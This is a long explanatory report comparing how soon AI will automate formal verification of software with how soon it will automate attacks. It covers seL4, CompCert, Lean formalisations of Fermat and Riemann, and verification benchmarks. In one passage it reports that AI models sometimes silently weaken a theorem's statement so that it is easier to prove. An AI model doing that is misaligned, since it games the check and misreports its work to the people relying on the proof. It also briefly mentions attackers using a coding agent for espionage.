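# When AI Will Automate Formal Verification and Secure Code, Compared with AI Attacks on Software

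## Proving software correct, and dating its automation

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked mathematics, that a program meets its specification for every input and situation the specification covers. The specification states precisely what the program must do or must never do, and the proof establishes nothing beyond that. Specialists write these proofs using software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). For decades the work was so slow that very little software was verified.

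AI systems built on large language models can now write many of these proofs. Similar systems can also find vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use, and write working exploits for them. If proofs become easy to produce well before attacks do, defenders can rule out whole classes of flaw in advance, but if attacks become easy first, defenders will have to face them until proofs become easy too.

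### A function that copies bytes

The C function below copies `n` bytes from one buffer, a stretch of memory set aside for data, into another.

```c
void copy(const uint8_t *src, size_t n, uint8_t *dst)
{
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        dst[i] = src[i];
}
```

C does not check that either buffer holds `n` bytes. If `dst` is too short, the loop writes past its end into adjacent memory, and an attacker who controls the length and the bytes may be able to overwrite something the program depends on. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it should not. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the practical barriers to verification, attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory safety bugs.

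A memory-safety specification for `copy` requires the caller to guarantee the precondition that `src` points to `n` readable bytes and `dst` to `n` writable ones. If it holds, the function must read only `src[0]` to `src[n-1]` and write only `dst[0]` to `dst[n-1]`. To also cover correctness, the specification must add that the buffers do not overlap and that, on return, `dst[k]` equals `src[k]` for every `k` below `n`.

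The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop's first pass and after every pass. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n.

1. At the start i = 0, so the invariant holds.
2. The body runs only when i < n. Together with the invariant this gives 0 ≤ i < n, so by the precondition both `src[i]` and `dst[i]` lie inside their buffers.
3. The loop then adds one to i. Since i was below n, it is now at most n, and the invariant still holds.
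4. The quantity n − i shrinks by one on each pass, so the loop ends.

Suppose the programmer had typed `i <= n`, a common slip. Step 2 needs i < n, which the loop test no longer guarantees, so the proof fails at i = n, where the function writes one byte too many. A test could easily miss this, because the extra byte may land in unused padding and the program carries on. Callers must also meet the precondition, so if code takes `n` from a network packet without checking it, verification of that code will fail at the call.

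Testing, by contrast, covers only the runs that somebody tries. Fuzzing covers many more by generating very many inputs, which a small program called a fuzz harness feeds to the software to try to make it crash, but it can still miss the inputs that matter. Compilers, which turn source code into machine code, allow an unusually direct comparison of software with and without a correctness proof. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years of running compilers on randomly generated C programs. Every compiler tested crashed on at least one valid input and silently produced wrong code on another. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, and about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the version then under development, according to a passage from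 the paper reproduced in *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs* (2019).

### Five jobs, and the one a machine can mark

"Verifying a program" bundles together several kinds of work, and AI does not help equally with all of them.

| Job | What it produces | Can a proof checker score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal semantics | A mathematical description of what each instruction of a language or processor does | No |
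| Specification | The statement of what the program must do or never do | No |
| Proof | An argument that the program, under the semantics, meets the specification | Yes |
| Checking | A verdict on the finished proof | The checker does this job itself |
| Upkeep | Revised specifications and repaired proofs after the code changes | The repaired proofs, yes; the revised specifications, no |

The proof checker, or kernel, is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each finished proof. It is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain that in Rocq the user's commands only build a candidate proof, which the kernel then checks from scratch. Any tool, even an unreliable one, can therefore propose the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, concludes that it does not matter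 if language models produce nonsense, since the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Automated theorem proving, the search by machine for a proof of a given formal statement, suits AI so well because a proof checker can grade every attempt automatically and almost indisputably. Autoformalisation, the translation of informal mathematics or requirements into formal statements and proofs, has this advantage only partly, because the checker can verify the proofs but not whether the formal statements match what the person meant.

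A program can be proved correct against a wrong specification. One specification for a `copy` function, from the mailing list of Frama-C, a toolset for analysing C programs, requires that the two arrays be equal when the function returns. Because it doesn't limit what the function may write, a function that fills both arrays with zeros satisfies it, and a checker would accept the proof. The version in *Why is my ACSL contract failing on my copy function*, a programmer's question based on a Fraunhofer Society teaching text, prevents this with a line that permits writes only to the destination array. Professionally written specifications can also be wrong. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, one of which is an encryption library from Amazon's cloud division.

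A programming language may have no formal semantics at all. The same essay cites COBOL, which is still common in banks and government. Each vendor's dialect would need its own semantics, and one attempt in the 1990s covered 40% of the language, by its developers' own account.

### What a proof takes on trust

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold: the specification, the semantics, the proof checker, the hardware and any unverified code in between. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, the main account of CompCert, lists what was still in the trusted base after his proof: the semantics of C and of PowerPC assembly; the unverified parser, assembler and linker; the tools that turned his Coq code into a running program; and Coq itself. Of these, Leroy worried most about the semantics and least about Coq.

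Kleppmann calls it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a checker, but Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate of one critical bug a year in Coq. They also show that a user can introduce a contradiction as an axiom. Their example declares a natural number smaller than 0 where the programmer meant smaller than 10. No such number exists, so the axiom creates a contradiction, and the checker will then accept a proof of any statement. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that CompCert's designers would accidentally trigger a checker bug in a way that let a faulty optimisation through. That seems right for human authors, but it is less reassuring when the author is an AI system that keeps revising until the checker accepts, because such a search can reach unusual cases that no person would try.

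*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher's account of AI-written proofs, warns of a more ordinary danger, that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem's statement to make it easier to prove. Somebody still has to read the statement to check that it says what was intended.

Tests rest on assumptions too, chiefly that the test inputs resemble real ones, so the limits of proof do not make testing safer (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017, *Provably Trustworthy Systems*). The same paper reports an unusually good trial of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. An American military research programme put seL4 into the mission computer of an unmanned Boeing helicopter and gave professional attackers full control of a Linux system running on top of it. The attackers could not break out to affect the rest of the aircraft's software, though they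 had broken into the baseline versions of the programme's test vehicles. The seL4 proofs do not rule out leaks through timing, however, which a clever attacker might still exploit. Regehr, in *Trust, But Verify*, sensibly argues that it is still worth having an independent way to test proved code.

### The price before AI

seL4 is the standard measure of what all this cost. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, of which the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel had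 taken 2.2. Kleppmann works the total out at 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code.

Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Many came from simple mistakes, such as typing errors, but were still serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

CompCert took less work, at 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years in Leroy's first account. Later figures are higher because the compiler grew. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) reports 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, and the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* reports roughly 100,000 lines and 6 person-years by 2018. In the first version, 76% of the Coq text was correctness proof, 14% was the compiler and 10% was semantics.

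The division of effort between specification and proof matters a good deal for AI, because only the proof can be checked automatically. *AI for Program Verification* (Cadar and Roychoudhury, 2025) calls specification one of the most expensive and difficult stages and cites seL4's 200,000 lines in support, but most of those lines are proof. seL4's top-level specification was 4,900 lines long and took about four person-months. The paper's point is stronger for the conditions that each function needs, which are numerous and tedious to write. These conditions are internal, so an error in one usually makes a neighbouring proof fail. An error in the top-level specification doesn't make any proof fail, which is one reason people dispute whether a model should be allowed to write it.

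The effort of maintaining a proof is harder to estimate. In the seL4 project, a simple new system call took a day to build and less than a week to prove. A change to how the kernel handled replies between programs touched under 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions throughout the proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) described seL4's proof as the only formal proof of its scale that anyone had kept current as the system evolved, over almost a decade.

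With costs like these it is easy to see why verification stayed rare. For most systems, Kleppmann argues, the expected cost of the bugs was lower than the cost of proving them absent, and in any case the users paid for the bugs while the developer would have paid for the proof. He guesses that a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. In their 2017 paper Klein and colleagues put seL4 at about five times the cost of good ordinary engineering, though cheaper than the most demanding forms of security certification. (That second comparison is soft. The 2009 paper prices certification at $10,000 a line, and the team's own statistics page at $1,000.)

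*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* infers from seL4 data that proof effort grows with the square of code size. If that relationship held for Linux, its 40 million lines would need about 128 million person-years, based on an optimistic 8 person-years for seL4's roughly 10,000 lines. The extrapolation is too large to be reliable, but the steep growth in effort does explain why projects chose small targets.

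Even software with a finished proof often went unused. According to the essay, miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic, took ten years to develop and has been adopted little compared with the unverified OpenSSL, partly because applications would have to be rewritten to call it.

### Three stages for proof and for attack

Whether AI automates proving software correct before it automates attacking it depends on what counts as automated. This report distinguishes three stages. A capability is *demonstrated* when somebody has done it once, *repeatable* when others have done it again at a known cost, and *widespread* when it is in ordinary use. The seL4 team made a similar distinction in 2017, writing that verification had to become "routine, repeatable, and affordable".

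Proof reaches the first stage when an AI system has written a proof for one real program, a checker has accepted it, and people have read the specification and found it adequate. It reaches the second when other teams have done the same for other programs and reported the cost and the hours of expert help. It reaches the third when ordinary developers ship verified code and ordinary systems run it. Attack reaches the first stage with one working AI-made exploit against real software, the second when others produce such exploits at a known cost, and the third when attackers use them routinely. How much attackers gain from routine use also depends on the exposure window, the time during which a working exploit exists and a given system has not yet installed the fix.

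*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a February 2026 project in which a researcher used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to prove that one transformation in CertiRocq, a verified compiler under development, was correct. The agent had an earlier human proof of a related transformation to imitate. It drafted lemmas, ran the checker, diagnosed the errors and tried again, sometimes overnight, while the researcher chose the next target and explained the reasoning when it got stuck. The work produced 7,800 lines of proof in about 96 hours, while a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. On the attack side, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group likely used Claude Code to orchestrate an espionage campaign.

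The two sides are therefore roughly level at the demonstrated stage. Repeatability is harder to judge. The same researcher later mechanised a 45-page handwritten proof over a weekend, and other teams report results of similar size, but specialists were operating the tools and the account gives no price per proof. At the widespread stage, attack is more likely to come first. A single campaign does not make AI attack widespread, but the attackers needed no cooperation from their targets, whereas a verified compiler protects only those who switch to it. CompCert has been available for well over a decade, and one of the most popular developer surveys does not list it as an option.

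## Mathematics first: Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

The largest proofs that AI systems have written for a proof checker are in mathematics. One of the best documented is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed a proof around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct one in 1995. His proof was 129 pages long and hard to check by hand. Two months into the review of his first version, a referee's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair.

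### Eleven days of agent work

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project in 2024 to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Prove2Me* that the project has five years of funding and that Buzzard acknowledged he could not finish it alone. The plan for its first phase is 86 pages long. Much of the work is spelling out steps that no mathematician would bother to write down. While preparing exercises for undergraduates, Buzzard found that Lean required a proof that 2 is not equal to 1, according to *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths*, a Science News review of a history of Lean.

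In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written in 11 days. Dozens of Claude agents working in parallel produced 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics. They proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. The agents followed an existing proof, Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's, and supplied everything that such a text leaves out.

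Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, occasionally gave the agents high-level instructions, such as to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon. Instructions like this set priorities and don't supply any mathematics, although seeing which parts are urgent takes some knowledge of the proof.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. About 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof are left over from these attempts. The work succeeded after Peng moved it to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics that he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. The agents used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments a language model writes) from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic doesn't give the cost in dollars.

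Lean accepted the proof with only its three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one already in Mathlib. Buzzard reviewed the proof and judged that it proves the theorem assuming only the axioms of mathematics. He also thought that AI-written formalisations were now "robust enough to be built upon", and called the result a big step towards formalising the modern mathematical literature. He attributed the figure of 11 days to Anthropic's researchers. Anybody can download the proof and run the checker on it, but the claims about speed and the small amount of human help rest on the company's own account.

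### Propose, check, repair

Agents of this kind work in a loop with the proof checker. The loop is easier to follow with a small example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The example comes from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), a critique of AI formalisation.

1. The model proposes a proof. Suppose it starts by factorising the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)².
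2. Lean checks each step and rejects this one, because the product multiplies out to x³ + x² − x − 1. The error message gives the line at fault and what remains unproved there.
3. The model reads the error and tries (x − 1)²(x + 1) instead, which Lean accepts. The model then adds that a square is never negative and that x + 1 is not negative on this range.
4. The loop stops when Lean accepts the whole proof, with no gaps and no added axioms.

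A theorem the size of Fermat's will not come out of this loop in one piece, so the agents split it into lemmas, smaller theorems that together imply the large one. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. Choose more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube. The theorem is that some chosen corner then has at least √n chosen neighbours. An agent first writes a short proof that takes three lemmas for granted:

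- A certain matrix of 1s, −1s and 0s records which corners are neighbours, and half of its eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a matrix) equal √n.
- If one keeps only the rows and columns of the chosen corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n.
- That eigenvalue cannot exceed the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has.

Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved them. Each lemma then becomes a separate task that another agent can take on without loading the rest of the project, and the theorem is proved once every lemma is. In this project, one agent relied on a lemma that a second agent disproved, and the first agent then restated it with the missing boundary condition.

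Agents also need to find and reuse what others have proved. Prove2Me stores a plain-language description with each statement so that agents can search before they start on a new lemma. It keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so changing a proof does not make Lean recompile everything that depends on it. It also maps which theorems depend on which, and the agents on the Fermat project used this map to decide what to prove next.

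Other projects give some idea of the cost. Chen and colleagues compare several of their own with another group's earlier project, which used a very large number of agents to formalise a textbook.

| Source text | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook (earlier project) | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 |
| Textbook on bandit algorithms | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
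| Paper on exact matrix completion | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Textbook on linear optimisation | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

The drop from $100,000 to $400 exaggerates the savings, because the first figure is an estimate at metered prices and the others are flat monthly subscriptions, which may not reflect the computing used. The later projects also had newer models, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the platform. Still, more than one group has now formalised substantial mathematics and published what it cost, so this capability has reached the repeatable stage.

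### The checker's verdict as a reward

The loop works only if the model proposes good steps often enough, and the checker can help train a model that does. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For proofs, the simplest version gives the model a formal statement, collects many candidate proofs and runs the checker on each, scoring accepted proofs 1 and rejected proofs 0. A proof checker will almost never reward an answer that only looks right, as a human grader might. But if every attempt at a statement fails, the model learns nothing from it, so training needs problems at many levels of difficulty.

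Google DeepMind's AlphaProof showed in 2024 how well this could work. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), its developers automatically translated 80 million statements into Lean and trained the system on them. Together with AlphaGeometry, a system for geometry problems, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 28 points out of 42, the level of a silver medal. Translation errors matter little in training, because a mistranslated statement is still a precise problem to practise on, but they matter a great deal when somebody intends to rely on the statement.

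### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Fermat project formalised an existing proof. Two other results claimed that autumn would, if correct, settle open questions, both on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of seven problems with a $1 million prize each.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that it can. A fluid that starts at rest, pushed by a smooth external force, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents working at once found the argument in 88 hours, using roughly 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.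 The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng suggested.

This result has not been fully confirmed. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported in September that nobody had independently verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. The European Mathematical Society wrote only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". In October Bastounis and colleagues accepted that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but argued that the written paper still needs ordinary peer review.

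The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function other than the negative even integers has real part 1/2. These zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of about 17 million lines that he had developed with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he published a four-page statement but no human-readable proof, so the case for the result rested almost entirely on the Lean files.

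Within a day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which promotes Lean's development and use, and the Mathlib Initiative certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the verifiers exported the proof in an inert form, so that malicious code in the original files could not affect the result, and ran several independent checkers on it. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

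These precautions greatly reduce the worry that an AI system might stumble on a bug in a proof checker, because the same false proof would have to get past several separately written programs. According to a Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), all 175,187 modules compiled and two comparison tools matched the five main theorems to their intended statements. A further run of the full export through Lean's standard kernel was still going on 22 November, but the completed checks had found no errors. Alpöge's library also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for wider classes of functions.

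Mathematicians have taken longer to understand the proof than the checkers took to accept it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, and that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, had said no human yet fully understands the proof. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

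### What a checked proof can miss

Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT the wrong factorisation above as if it were a finished proof and asked for a Lean version. It returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Lean rightly accepted this proof of a true theorem, but that did not show whether the user's argument was valid. The loop rewards any proof that passes, whether or not it follows the user's argument, so even a sound argument may be replaced.

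They found the same thing in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written paper controls the derivatives of a function using four further derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. An estimate involving the fluid's pressure also differs in its bound and method. Neither mismatch casts doubt on the final Lean theorem, but either one means that the Lean proof doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct.

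For software, this kind of mismatch is mostly harmless. People who run a verified program need it to meet its specification, whether or not the proof follows an existing written argument. A mismatch in the statement itself is far more serious.

Bastounis and colleagues show how easily this can happen, using a number defined as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution. For one choice of equation, there is a solution for every n, so the number does not exist. But Lean's library function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function compiles, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that was never properly defined.

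Similar conventions could hide flaws in programs. In Lean, 2 - 4 is 0 for natural numbers, whereas unsigned subtraction in C wraps around to a very large number. If a Lean model of a C program uses natural numbers for a buffer length, the model can be provably safe while the C code writes far past the end of the buffer.

Formal statements have also been wrong on a large scale. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who examined the result, one of whom found no accurate statements in a book for which Meta had claimed 56% of the target statements. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. Chen and colleagues cite a separate audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to their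 sources.

Their own remedy is to have people check a small core (the main theorem, its definitions and the most important lemmas) and leave everything else to the proof checker. To help people who cannot read Lean, a separate agent that has not seen the source translates each core statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the two versions. Bastounis and colleagues object that the translation back may also be unfaithful. That is true, but an error would then get through only if the second translation happened to hide the mistake in the first. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a text has a faithful translation. This limits full automation, but a person can still check a particular statement carefully.

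### Why mathematics came before software

Leo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 as a tool for checking code, but mathematicians adopted it and spent years building its library, according to Science News. That library later gave AI developers the large stock of advanced mathematics they needed for training. Verified software has no shared collection as broad, and much of what a software proof needs, such as loop invariants, is specific to one program.

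Mathematics also has settled definitions. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. When Alpöge's proof appeared some 20 months later, the people checking it could compare his theorem with a statement that others had already published. There is no such agreed reference for what a web browser or a payroll system should do.

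Even in mathematics, definitions can cause trouble when the subject is less settled. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements, includes one that a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy. Until September 2026, that statement also depended on a contradictory axiom, so nothing could have met its definition.

Finally, the statements of famous theorems tend to be short. Fermat's Last Theorem can be written in Lean like this:

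```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

A reader can compare this Lean statement with the English version in a minute, and doesn't need to read the 13 million lines behind it. The top-level specification of seL4 is far longer, and a specification of that kind, unlike Fermat's theorem, has to change when the system does.

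In other respects software may be the easier subject. The proof for the byte-copying loop needed only simple arithmetic, and many software proofs are similarly shallow, though very long. The seL4 proof took its team years, whereas Claude wrote one about 65 times as long in 11 days. Lines in different proof assistants are not equivalent, and machine-written proofs are often padded, but the gap is large enough to suggest that writing proofs will not be the main obstacle for much longer. A commenter on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) expects the difficulty to move to deciding what the specification should be, but adds that this will get easier too, because people can revise a specification and try again much more easily when proofs take little effort.

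## Tests of AI-written verified code

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that AI systems could also write long software proofs quickly. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring, show how far skill at mathematics carries over to programs. Their scores are easy to misread, because "AI-written verified code" can mean any of three tasks:

1. The model receives a program and a specification, and writes only the proof.
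2. The model receives a specification, and writes both the program and the proof.
3. The model receives a request in ordinary English, and writes the specification as well.

The second task is the closest to solved, at least for short, standalone programs. Results on the first task are as good for small examples but much worse for code from large projects. The third task is the furthest from solved, and a proof checker can score only part of it.

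### What programs add to a proof

The copy loop needed only the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n, which a programmer can almost read off the code, but many invariants are harder to find. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that sorts the values at even positions of a list in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. One loop splits the values alternately into two lists, `evens` and `odds`. Further loops sort each list, and a final loop interleaves the sorted values. The theorem is only that the function always finishes without an error and returns as many values as it received.

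The final loop fails if either list runs out early, so the proof must establish the length of each list. It needs the invariant that, after the first loop has dealt i values, `evens` holds (i + 1)/2 values and `odds` holds i/2, both rounded down. An invariant stating only that the two lists hold i values in total is too weak, because it allows one list to hold all of them.

1. At the start i = 0, and both formulas give 0.
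2. If i is even, the loop adds a value to `evens`. Raising i by one then increases the first formula by one and leaves the second unchanged.
3. If i is odd, the loop adds a value to `odds`, and only the second formula increases.
4. At the end i = n. With five values, `evens` holds three and `odds` holds two, exactly as many as the final loop reads.

This invariant isn't written in the code, so the model has to come up with it. If the invariant it chooses is too weak, the first failure may appear in a different loop.

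A sorting routine also overwrites its list as it runs, whereas a mathematical list never changes once defined. Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean, represents each write as a function that builds a new list from the old one. Every swap takes two writes, and the proof must show that neither changes the list's length, since otherwise a later read might go out of range. The finished proof for this sorting function is 336 lines long, for 67 lines of Rust, and it doesn't show that the output is in the right order.

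Finally, proofs about large programs rely on definitions and lemmas specific to each project. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 software projects written in Lean. The average theorem depends, directly or indirectly, on about 38 definitions and lemmas from other files in the same project, while theorems in PutnamBench, a benchmark based on a university mathematics competition, depend on none.

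### Leaving the proof to a solver

Some verification tools automate most of the proof. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for Rust, the programmer writes the specification and the loop invariants next to the code. The tool turns them into logical formulas called verification conditions and passes these to an automatic solver. For the copy loop, one condition is that 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n together imply 0 ≤ i < n, which a solver proves immediately. In Lean, somebody has to write the proof, although Lean can automate many routine steps.

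AI systems did much better when a solver helped with the proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives results from the Vericoding Benchmark, a 2025 benchmark of the second task in which the same 172 problems appear in several languages. At least one model solved 95.9% of them in Dafny, which uses a solver, but only 44.2% in Lean. On DafnyBench, where models fill in missing hints for the solver, the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to 89% in a 2025 rerun with the same prompts and scoring.

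A solver may run out of time, however, and *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user then has no other way to finish the proof. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) notes that solver-backed tools also struggle when a program's correctness depends on difficult mathematics. Users must also trust the solver itself, whereas Lean's small kernel checks every finished proof.

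Lean can also reduce the number of other assumptions. Ma and colleagues modelled the same 500 software fixes in several tools. They needed 264 unproved assumptions about the surrounding code in Nagini, a solver-backed tool for Python, but only 3 in Lean, where they could usually define the surrounding functions directly.

### The same specifications a year later

AI agents have since closed most of the gap between Dafny and Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reused 423 of the Lean specifications in the 2025 benchmark, including the 172 above. The model had to write both the program and the proof for each one.

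| Model and set-up | Share of the 423 solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, in the 2025 study | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4, in nearly the same set-up | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 as an agent, up to 10 model calls per task | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 as an agent, up to 50 model calls per task | 95.0% |

The most closely matched comparison between the two years shows a gain of only 2.1 points. Even that comparison is inexact, because Yao switched off the model's reasoning and the 2025 study did not record its reasoning setting. The gain since 2025 is 72.5 points with a larger budget and an agent that could reason, remember its earlier attempts and search Lean's library. Yao did not give GPT-5 the same advantages, so these figures do not show how much of the gain comes from the newer model. The runs with 10 calls cost about 15 cents per task at list prices, on favourable assumptions about caching.

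Allowing more calls helped most on 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography uses heavily. GPT-5.4 had solved 12 of them after 10 calls, 20 after 20, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. Yao suggests that the model may stick with its first strategy for many attempts before trying a better one.

If so, trying several strategies at once should help. Yao built a system in which a parent agent gives subagents different advice, then builds on the most promising partial proof. With GPT-5.4 and the same limit of 50 calls, the system solved only 67.8% of tasks. A later version that kept each subagent's whole conversation solved more tasks of medium difficulty using fewer tokens, but the plain agent still did better on the hardest ones.

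MAESTRO, built by Li and colleagues, uses more of the information from failed attempts. An agent that cannot finish a proof reports what it tried, which facts it lacked and whether it found a counterexample. A coordinator reads all the reports and can give new advice, correct a false lemma or abandon an approach. This is especially useful for software, where a proof may fail because the program is wrong. If a checked counterexample shows a bug, the coordinator sends the program back for repair and replans the proof for the new version. MAESTRO solved 76 of the 77 tasks in AlgoVeri, a benchmark of classical algorithms, compared with 65 for the best earlier system that Li and colleagues cite.

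### Whole repositories and translated Rust

VeriSoftBench, published in February 2026, tests the first task under more realistic conditions. Its theorems come from projects such as compilers, type systems and cryptographic circuits. Each general-purpose model had eight attempts at each theorem, with up to three rounds of repair.

Gemini 3 Pro did best, proving 41.0% of the theorems when given only the definitions and lemmas relevant to the known proof, and 34.8% when given the whole repository, or as much of it as would fit. Finding the right lemmas is therefore only part of the difficulty. On the two largest projects, the scores were 17.6% and 10.9%. Failures were more common where definitions built on other definitions in long chains, although the correlation was modest (−0.36). Tan built a similar benchmark from a Lean verification of a cryptographic library, and early results on it were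 also weak.

Specialised training in mathematics did not carry over well. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, scores 92.6% on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, but proved only 5.6% of the VeriSoftBench theorems. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model had up to 1,024 attempts at each miniF2F problem and eight at each VeriSoftBench theorem. Xin and colleagues did not separate the effect of fewer attempts from that of unfamiliar definitions.

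Existing lemmas greatly improved results. On an easier subset of 100 theorems, models also had the earlier lemmas from the same file. Aristotle, a specialised prover from the company Harmonic, proved 69% of these theorems, and Gemini 3 Pro proved 65%. Gemini's score fell to 41% without the extra lemmas. Extending a well-organised proof will probably be much easier for an AI system than starting one.

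VeriSoftBench probably understates what AI systems could do by the autumn of 2026. The models it tested date from late 2025, and the general-purpose ones worked from a fixed prompt instead of exploring the project as agents. Yao's results suggest that working as agents could, by itself, greatly change the scores.

By October, EasyProver, a system built by Ganguly and colleagues, had solved nearly all the tasks in several older benchmarks. It uses Claude Fable 5 without extra training. Its agents assign lemmas to subagents, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 subagents. EasyProver proved 588 of the 600 verification conditions (98%) in NTP4VC, a benchmark drawn from industrial code. Earlier provers had proved at most 3% of the same conditions. EasyProver also proved 669 of the 672 mathematics problems in PutnamBench, so a strong general model can do well at both mathematics and software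 verification.

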